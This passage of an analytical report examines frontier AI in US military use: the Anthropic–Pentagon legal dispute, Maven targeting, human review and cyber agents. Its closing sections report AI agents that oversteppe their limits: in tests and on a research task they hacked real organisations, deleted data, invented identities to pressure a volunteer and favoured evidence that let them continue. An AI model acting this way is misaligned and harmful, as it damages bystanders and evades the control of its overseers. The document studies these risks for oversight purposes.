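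On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson objected that the words around "otherwise manipulate" all concern hostile or deceptive conduct. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, even a company able to send ordinary software updates could count as a risk.

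On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

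### Exceptions and reversals

The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. In August it was still discussing work with the company on its new model, Mythos. The Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected users to regain access to both models once the controls were lifted. In this dispute, the government cut off access to models that the developer was willing to supply.

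On 5 October the Defense Department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said Claude was part of Maven, where analysts used it for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Emil Michael had claimed in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He had an interest in making the change look complete, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is unclear how much the department was still using Claude.

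Use of Claude was growing elsewhere in government. On 27 October Anthropic announced a discount deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the deal covers federal, state and local bodies but doesn't change the Pentagon's designation.

### Who should set the limits

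The first of Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons, is mainly about reliability. According to Harris and Cho, the company considers current frontier models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and thinks such use would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how it conducts operations. The second limit, on surveillance, is more about values and gaps in the law, since Anthropic thinks AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators did not foresee.

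The department mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them must decide how the country fights. Anthropic's executives are unelected and see little of the military situation. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold important technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that it won't refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation.

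Both arguments have merit. The developer is better placed to judge how often its model fails, while elected officials have the better claim to decide whether a war justifies the risk. A sensible arrangement would let the company put its evidence on record before officials decide. A contract that allows "any lawful use" does not provide for that, and the uses it allows can expand when the rules change. For example, if officials waived the senior review in the second week of a war, they could use the model in more ways without any change to the contract.

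Anthropic's limits would not have prevented most early fielding. They allowed offensive cyber operations and let analysts use Claude to identify targets for a person to approve. The dispute was over a narrow set of uses, which weakens the claim that Anthropic was trying to run the war. It also means that even if the company won completely, the department's own reviewers would still be responsible for most of the dangerous uses.

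Other developers seem to have accepted the department's terms. The agreements for classified networks cover "lawful operational use", and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. The announcements don't show whether any company obtained its own limits in the detailed terms. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the department.

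Developers have been under more pressure to accept since the appeals ruling. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that developers cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials were arguing for one side, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

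### The no-disable and termination clauses

NSPM-11 turned the department's position into policy for all the national security agencies. It directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This wording leaves it slightly unclear whether approval would also permit disabling a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests it would, since it describes the rule as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

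The rule is reasonable because no military wants a supplier to shut down its software during a landing, and a hacker who took over the supplier could shut it down too. But the rule also prevents the supplier from responding quickly to a fault that only it has noticed.

A second clause directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report them to the White House within 30 days.

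The memorandum does not mention usage policies, so a company could argue that a purely contractual limit gives it no "capability to prevent use". That argument is harder to make about a trained refusal, which does stop the model from doing something. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what is lawful. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that Congress should set the limits. Horowitz, his co-author, asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies.

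### A fault in the second week

Suppose a headquarters in Hawaii uses a frontier model to summarise reports of shipping near Taiwan. On the tenth day of the war, the developer's engineers find that the model drops a report that contradicts earlier ones in about 1 of every 200 long batches.

The developer knows about the fault but doesn't know that officers use the summaries to help choose targets, and the headquarters doesn't know that anything is missing from them. The developer would probably warn its contract office or the firm that hosts the model, and somebody would then have to get the warning onto the classified network and to the right staff. Cleared engineers on site could check the headquarters' logs the same day, but they might not be allowed to send examples to uncleared colleagues, who would have to reproduce the fault with invented reports.

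The developer can immediately withdraw the model from its commercial customers, but it cannot alter or withdraw the copy in Hawaii. The commander there can stop using it, and the department can withdraw it everywhere. However, NSPM-11 itself does not require the developer to report the fault or any official to act on the report.

If the headquarters processes 2,000 long batches a day, about 10 summaries a day will be missing a report. Engineers need four days to repair the model, and approval, transfer and a short test take three more, so about 70 summaries will be faulty over that week. If one in 20 concerns a ship officers are considering attacking, three or four of those decisions will rest on incomplete information. The best immediate response is probably to split the reports into short batches and have a person read the originals before any attack. The headquarters could then keep using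 the model for everything else.

That response depends on a precise warning. The Army's 1991 warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times" was too vague to help them. A developer that fears losing its contracts may describe a fault vaguely or delay reporting it until it is certain. The quickest repair might be to train the model to decline long batches, but the appeals court treated trained restrictions as manipulation, so the developer would be wise to get written approval first.

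If the headquarters has to stop using the model altogether, it can go back to an older version, switch to another company's model or return to manual work. An older version may have the same fault. Another company's model is the best choice if staff have already tested it on the same reports and the servers can handle the extra load. NSPM-11 makes this switch easier because it directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors. If the faulty model does 60% of the work and the other model does 40%, the second model's load will rise to two and a half times its usual level. Manual work is the safest choice only if enough people still know how to do it.

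### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. During a war over Taiwan, the government could plausibly use it to give military work priority on a developer's servers and engineers' time, or to obtain more copies of a model the company already sells.

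It is much less clear that the act could force a company to drop its usage limits, as Hegseth threatened. The government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. That argument is fairly strong for contractual limits, since the software would be the same. But removing trained refusals would mean making a different model, and the company could reply that the act does not oblige it to make one. It might also object that the government was forcing it to express views it rejects. Judge Lin mentioned the threat only because it contradicted the designation, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. She did not decide what the act could compel.

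A company might have to comply before a court rules on its challenge. The D.C. Circuit issued its judgment 206 days after the formal designation, even though it had expedited the case. The government can order engineers to deliver a model, but it would still rely on them to explain honestly what the model does badly, and they may be less forthcoming under orders.

### Dependence after the war

The department's break with Anthropic is the best available evidence of how hard it is to stop using a fielded model. Hegseth wanted Claude removed and other companies were eager to replace it, but the removal still took about 220 days from his announcement, more than five times as long as a six-week battle. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

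The same episode shows that a force can replace a supplier while fighting. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision, but no public evidence suggests that the change caused a disaster. The department already has several models on its networks, so it could probably make the next change faster.

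Giving up frontier models altogether would be much harder. Habits form quickly, and one official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. After a long war, many officers would never have done the work any other way, and the people who had might have left. The department would also have built its staffing and data systems around the models. A tool that officials accepted as an emergency measure could therefore stay in use after the emergency, even if nobody had completed the tests that the war cut short. One simple precaution is to make each wartime approval expire on a fixed date, so that keeping the model requires a new decision. The department would also have to keep enough people who can do the work without the model, so that it could refuse to renew the approval.

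## Intelligence fusion and targeting, and what human approval is worth

Claude was hard to remove largely because it worked inside the Maven targeting software. An officer still approves each strike, but mostly sees what software has already selected and summarised, often with little time to check it.

### One ferry in the strait

Suppose a Chinese vehicle ferry leaves Xiamen during a landing on Taiwan, and an American headquarters has to decide whether it is carrying troops. The first clue is an intercepted message about vehicles loading at the ferry's berth. The staff cannot read all of that day's messages, but a model can translate them and pick out those that mention the ferry. It can also miss the next message, which explains that the vehicles are ambulances.

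Specialized software usually combines sightings, such as a radar contact and a satellite photo of a ferry taken nearby two hours earlier, into one track. A language model adds written reports, for example by matching a ferry mentioned in an intercepted message to the ship on radar. If two ferries crossed paths in the dark, the model may pick the wrong one. China can encourage such mistakes by sending military radio traffic from an empty ferry or by giving a troop carrier a civilian ship's identification signal.

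The model then nominates the ferry, meaning it proposes the ferry as a target and ranks it against other ships. It also suggests which submarine, aircraft or shore battery could hit the ferry in time. Ordinary planning software calculates range and fuel more reliably, so the language model mainly lets an officer ask for options in plain words.

Next the model drafts the strike file, the page or two that the approving officer reads. Language models sometimes invent details to fill gaps. If the file has a line for civilians and nobody has looked for any, the model may write that drone footage showed none. After the strike, the model reads the reports and judges whether the ferry sank. If it relies on the same mistaken track, it can record the sinking of a civilian ship as a success.

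Mistakes can also become more convincing as they are repeated. Suppose the intercept described the vehicles as "possibly military". A summary drops "possibly", the nomination cites the summary, and the file cites both. To the officer, these look like three sources that agree, but all three come from the same intercept.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as software that picked out objects in drone video so that analysts could spend less time watching it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and concern image recognition, so they are poor evidence about the language models added to Maven later.

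Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs on one map, much as Delta does for Ukraine on a smaller budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He clicked on an object to mark it as a detection, moved it into a workflow, compared ways to attack it and chose one, all in the same program. Claude was added to the system in late 2024, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

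On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. That status gives a system its own budget line and makes it about as permanent as anything the Pentagon buys. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) puts the 2027 allocation at $2.3 billion. Every regional command was using Maven by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

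Feinberg promised that making Maven a program of record would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". He also let the research under secretary's office change the deadline for any task that would delay delivery to the forces. It is unclear whether the department finished every task on time. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that, as a program of record, Maven could in theory go from proposing targets for human review to "doing targeting off of it", which he called a big deal.

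### Language models in the war with Iran

Officials have confirmed the broad outline. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, confirmed in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that people decide what to strike and when. Emil Michael's September remarks about Claude, ChatGPT and Grok confirm that Maven has used language models from at least three companies. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has since named Google's models and Nvidia's Nemotron as further replacements for Claude, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

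Accounts of what the models did in Iran come from unnamed people, and they differ. Two sources told The Washington Post that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026). The BBC's sources, as summarised in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, said the models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the smallest role of the three, in which the language models scan and summarise documents while the rest of Maven suggests targets and weapons.

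These accounts may be compatible. The Post's sources described the whole system, and the system's coordinates probably came from databases and sensors rather than from Claude. The most cautious interpretation is that language models read and summarised material and helped to rank targets. No public evidence shows one choosing a target by itself.

Even less is known about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which US forces reportedly also used Claude. Il Foglio reports that the appeals ruling in the Anthropic case discusses the operation, and that officials accused the company of endangering it by triggering the model's safeguards. The accusation comes from one side in a lawsuit and doesn't show what Claude was doing.

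### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials.

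The school was on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility. Planners fed that entry into Maven, which listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir maintains that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

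The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were another possible check, but none of their members reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and the one at Cooper's headquarters had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews weren't mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

Other sources dispute how far AI was to blame. Those who spoke to Albergotti blamed the people who built the target list over many years, and thought AI might have found the school through a simple internet search. Three people told CNN that the targeting platform carried warnings to re-check old intelligence but staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Sankar also denies that staff relied too much on Maven.

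The old data is the only cause that nearly all these accounts agree on. They conflict on whether the software gave a warning, and the remedy depends on which account is right. If it gave none, engineers can add one, as Palantir reportedly has. If staff ignored warnings, another alert will do little unless somebody has time to act on it.

### 266 nominations

Errors like the one at Minab begin with a bad record. Even with fresh data, a model would flag many civilian ships in crowded waters, as in the earlier example where half the alarms were false. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 vessels in the area are lawful targets, and the model finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

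| | Lawful targets | Other vessels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 200 | 3,800 | |
| The model nominates | 190 | 76 | 29% |
| Reviewers approve, if they catch half the errors | 190 | 38 | 17% |
| Reviewers approve, if they catch 66 of the 76 errors | 190 | 10 | 5% |

The table generously assumes that reviewers never reject a real target. Even so, reviewers who catch half the errors wrongly approve strikes on 38 ships. To bring the share of wrong targets down to 5%, they would have to catch about 87% of the model's errors.

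The share of wrong nominations rises as the campaign succeeds. If American forces sink 150 of the 200 targets, the same model will flag about 48 of the remaining 50 and again flag 76 ships that are not targets, so more than 60% of its nominations will be wrong. Staff can avoid some of these errors by keeping a list of ships they have already cleared. But commanders who are short of targets may be tempted to take weaker nominations more seriously. In the Iran war, Cooper had told Washington by July that his forces had mostly run through their target list, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

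### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

Reviewing 266 nominations takes about 89 hours at 20 minutes each, or about an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. With 20 minutes, an officer can open the original reports, compare old and new images and ask a colleague who knows Chinese ferries, while 20 seconds is only enough to read the summary and look at one picture.

Ten officers could do the longer review in about nine hours, but a ship making 15 knots would cover more than 130 nautical miles in that time, which is more than the width of the strait. The headquarters would need about 30 reviewers to finish in three hours. Otherwise, it would have to concentrate on the cases the model had marked as doubtful and hope that those were the right ones.

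Sankar claims that 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks to plan and now take one person four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a drop from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds. He was promoting his company's product, and planning is a separate task from approving. Many fixed targets are also reviewed for years before a war. Still, if planning takes 14 seconds and approval takes 20 minutes, approval becomes the slower step, and commanders in a hurry will try to shorten it.

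More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence beyond the target file. Suppose that in 30 of the 76 wrong nominations the file is wrong, as it was at Minab. An officer who reads every file perfectly but checks nothing else will reject the other 46 and approve those 30, so about 14% of approved targets will still be wrong. A second officer who reads the same files will not find those 30 either.

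Even quick approval has some value. An officer may know of a ceasefire due at dawn, or of a link between the target and China's nuclear forces. The officer is also answerable by name for the decision, and so has a reason to refuse a bad file. But a force can formally comply with the US policy on human judgment while its officers approve nearly everything.

### Automation bias

People often check less when a machine is helping them, which is called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges,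 students followed it about 65% of the time.

If officers accepted wrong nominations that often, they would approve 49 of the 76, and 21% of approved targets would be wrong. The comparison is loose, since the students had little at stake and their aid was far simpler than a frontier model. But related experiments with airline pilots found similar errors, so professional experience does not fully protect against them.

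Training may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to. This raises some concern about GenAI.mil, which has quickly given many people a little experience of AI. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained targeting staff might do better.

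### Israel's targeting systems

The most detailed claims about rapid approval in war come from Israel. Its former military chief, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during an earlier round of fighting. The military had previously found 50 a year there. The system, widely known as the Gospel, proposes buildings and other sites as targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about another system, Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The military checked a sample of several hundred, found about 90% correct and approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person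 was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The 10% is the share of nominations that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 29% in the shipping example, not the 2%. Quickly checking a person's sex could remove very few of these errors.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify or predict who is a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm case by case. The six officers' accounts support each other, but outsiders cannot check them, and the military has not published the review times or error rates that would settle the dispute.

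Lavender is not known to be a language model, so the case is mostly evidence about human review. A later example involves machine translation, which is closer to frontier models. In 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a rocket launcher. The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the people checking it initially missed the error. If the officer had not happened to notice, people who had been talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

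### Whether models could spare civilians

Minab also supports the argument for using more AI. People had left a school on a target list for years, although business listings and satellite pictures showed what it was. A model can check such sources for every target, every day.

The argument is strongest when the model looks for reasons to remove a target. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 that are wrong. A model finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Staff then have about 59 alarms to examine, which takes about 20 hours at 20 minutes each. A false alarm delays a strike, which is less harmful than sinking a ferry because a model wrongly nominated it. But people under pressure may click past the alarms, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab.

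Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards. A force that wanted to show that models protect civilians would have to measure several things that it seldom publishes:

- how many strikes hit the wrong target, as judged by investigators who do not rely on the same model or files
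- how many civilians died in total as well as per strike, because halving the error rate from 4% to 2% while going from 100 strikes a day to 500 raises the number of wrong strikes from 4 to 10
- how many wrong nominations reviewers catch, which staff can test by adding known civilian sites to the review queue and removing any that get through
- what happens when chance decides which target files get an extra check by a model

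More strikes could also save lives by shortening a war, but O'Connor's account of Iran is not encouraging, since the fighting there was still going on after nine months and many thousands of strikes. The Pentagon could supply some of the missing evidence now by publishing its Minab report with the warnings that staff received and how many minutes they spent on the file.

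## Autonomous agents in cyber operations

Armed forces would probably first let frontier models act alone in cyber operations, even though these are harder to oversee than missile strikes. An officer can at least look at the target file before a strike, whereas an agent inside an enemy's computer network may take many steps between reports, and some will never appear in a report.

### Why cyber would probably come first

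Cyber agents already exist, since a model that writes and repairs code can also look for weaknesses in it. A military needs no new ships or airfields to use one. Commanders can also deny responsibility for a while, because when a port's computers fail, a fault, a criminal or a foreign state could have caused the failure. The senior review does not cover cyber agents.

The start of a war would add time pressure. States often break into networks years before they plan to use the access. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Officials Detail Cyber Plan to Counter China* reports that Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of US Cyber Command, told senators that Chinese-linked groups had got into American telecommunications and critical infrastructure. The United States presumably has similar access in China. Once fighting starts, both sides will disconnect machines, change passwords and search harder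 for intruders, so access that took years to gain could be lost within days. Suppose a command has 30 human teams and 300 such openings. It would lose many of the openings before its teams could use them, whereas agents could try all 300 on the first night.

The US Army is trying to build autonomous agents for cyber operations. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes contractor documents that The Intercept obtained about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme is mainly for offensive missions, and according to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight." It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

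Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said of its AI agents in October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also said that no agent had "strayed" so far, The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports. That claim covers about six months of closely supervised work, and outsiders cannot judge how much it proves without knowing the number of runs. Eubank wants to loosen the limits on the agents step by step, and a war would probably lead the Army to loosen them more at each step.

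Less is public about other agencies. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force to assess how to run commercial models safely on their most sensitive systems. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, says the NSA and other agencies were using Anthropic's Mythos in April despite the Pentagon's designation of the company. Neither Cyber Command nor the NSA has published results.

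### Where a person could approve steps

An attacking agent would study a network, find a way in, move towards the target system, and then copy data or disable something. A person could approve the first entry, any move into another owner's network, and the final action. The last two approvals matter most because those steps determine who is harmed.

An agent needs a connection to get approval during a mission, and each message it sends to headquarters may reveal it. ECHOTRIBBLE's designers want it to report back as little as possible, and operators can choose its targets in advance. A person then approves the mission before it starts, much as with a drone that has no radio, but the agent's route to the target is less predictable.

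In defence, an agent reads network records, picks out suspicious activity and proposes a response, such as isolating a computer. A person can approve every step if there is time, and can usually undo a mistaken isolation by reconnecting the computer. The US Army has not yet decided which of these actions its agents may take alone. For now, they may not accept operational risk on their own, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*.

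### How capable the agents are

The best public measurements of AI hacking ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

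AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had much stronger security and no planted way in. AISI expected the test to last well beyond 2026. On 1 December, it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

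With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error started them further inside the network than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

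OpenAI had reached a similar judgment in September, when it first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical cyber level of its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

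Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real systems but no success against fully hardened targets, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, with success rates of 52% and 51% respectively. Evading detection matters more to a military than it might to a test designer, because an intruder that defenders notice on the first day is of little use later in the operation.

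China may not be far behind. AISI found that the open-weight Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Astra, the PLA could download a comparable model in early 2027, and no developer would be able to monitor its use. AISI doubts that the gap can simply be projected forward, because the latest jumps in capability came after the period it measured.

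### Agents told to hack

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly attacked systems without authorisation. In most known cases, they were taking a test of hacking skill and pursued its goal on systems outside the test.

The largest case began in July, when OpenAI agents in such a test broke into the real systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI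 paused some training for two weeks to tighten controls. It believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. That is limited reassurance in war, because a military that wants an agent to attack networks would have to remove the safeguards that block attacks.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents across seven test runs. All took place in exercises run by the same outside partner, which told Claude models they had no internet access although a configuration error had left them connected. The harm was more concrete than in most other cases. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model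 broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

In July Anthropic called these events closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment after a longer investigation, and now thinks the models were reckless and favoured evidence that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. This is worrying for wartime use, where proof that a network belongs to a bystander will rarely be unambiguous. Anthropic found no single reason why training produces this behaviour.

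AISI had its own incident later in July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought harm had been only narrowly avoided.

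OpenAI (2026) points out that AISI never told the agents how they could use the open internet. The programmer Willison was not at all surprised by the result under those conditions. Both points about the test are fair, but an offensive military agent would also have an internet connection, no cyber filter and a difficult target.

### An agent told to do research

The Australian case is different because nobody had asked for hacking. In June an OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. When it was denied some information on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it broke into the portal. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a minister who called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient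 records and said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion was worse than the damage itself. The company had recorded the intrusion by 12 August but told the Australian agency only on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An OpenAI executive later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice sooner, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents, so the well-known cases are only a small part of the total.

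### Ten runs in a simulation

In September AISI published a test designed around its July incident, this time wholly inside a simulation. With cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If p is the rate per run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is 1 − (1 − p)^10:

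- Astra: 1 − 0.708^10 ≈ 97%
- Sol: 1 − 0.937^10 ≈ 48%

Even a much lower rate adds up over many missions. To keep the chance of a stray attack below 5% over 100 missions, a force would need an agent that strays less than once in about 2,000 missions. By the rule of three, showing this would take nearly 6,000 trials with no stray attacks.

Real operations could go better than the simulation. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have pushed it towards unusual methods. Astra may also have attacked more freely because it suspected it was in a simulation. Once AISI had stated exactly what was in scope, Astra attacked only occasionally. A military could also add monitoring that the test left out.

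Real operations could also go worse than the measured rates suggest. A real target may be harder, and the agent may work for days. An enemy network has no clear boundary, and its owners may disguise what belongs to whom. Evaluation awareness may also have hidden some misbehaviour, which would make the measured rates too low. The runs would not be independent either, because copies of one model share its faults. One run can also affect another, as in AISI's July incident, when an agent left material online that later agents found and used. Shared faults make ten runs without misbehaviour more likely than the formula implies, but they also make it more likely that many agents go wrong on the same night.

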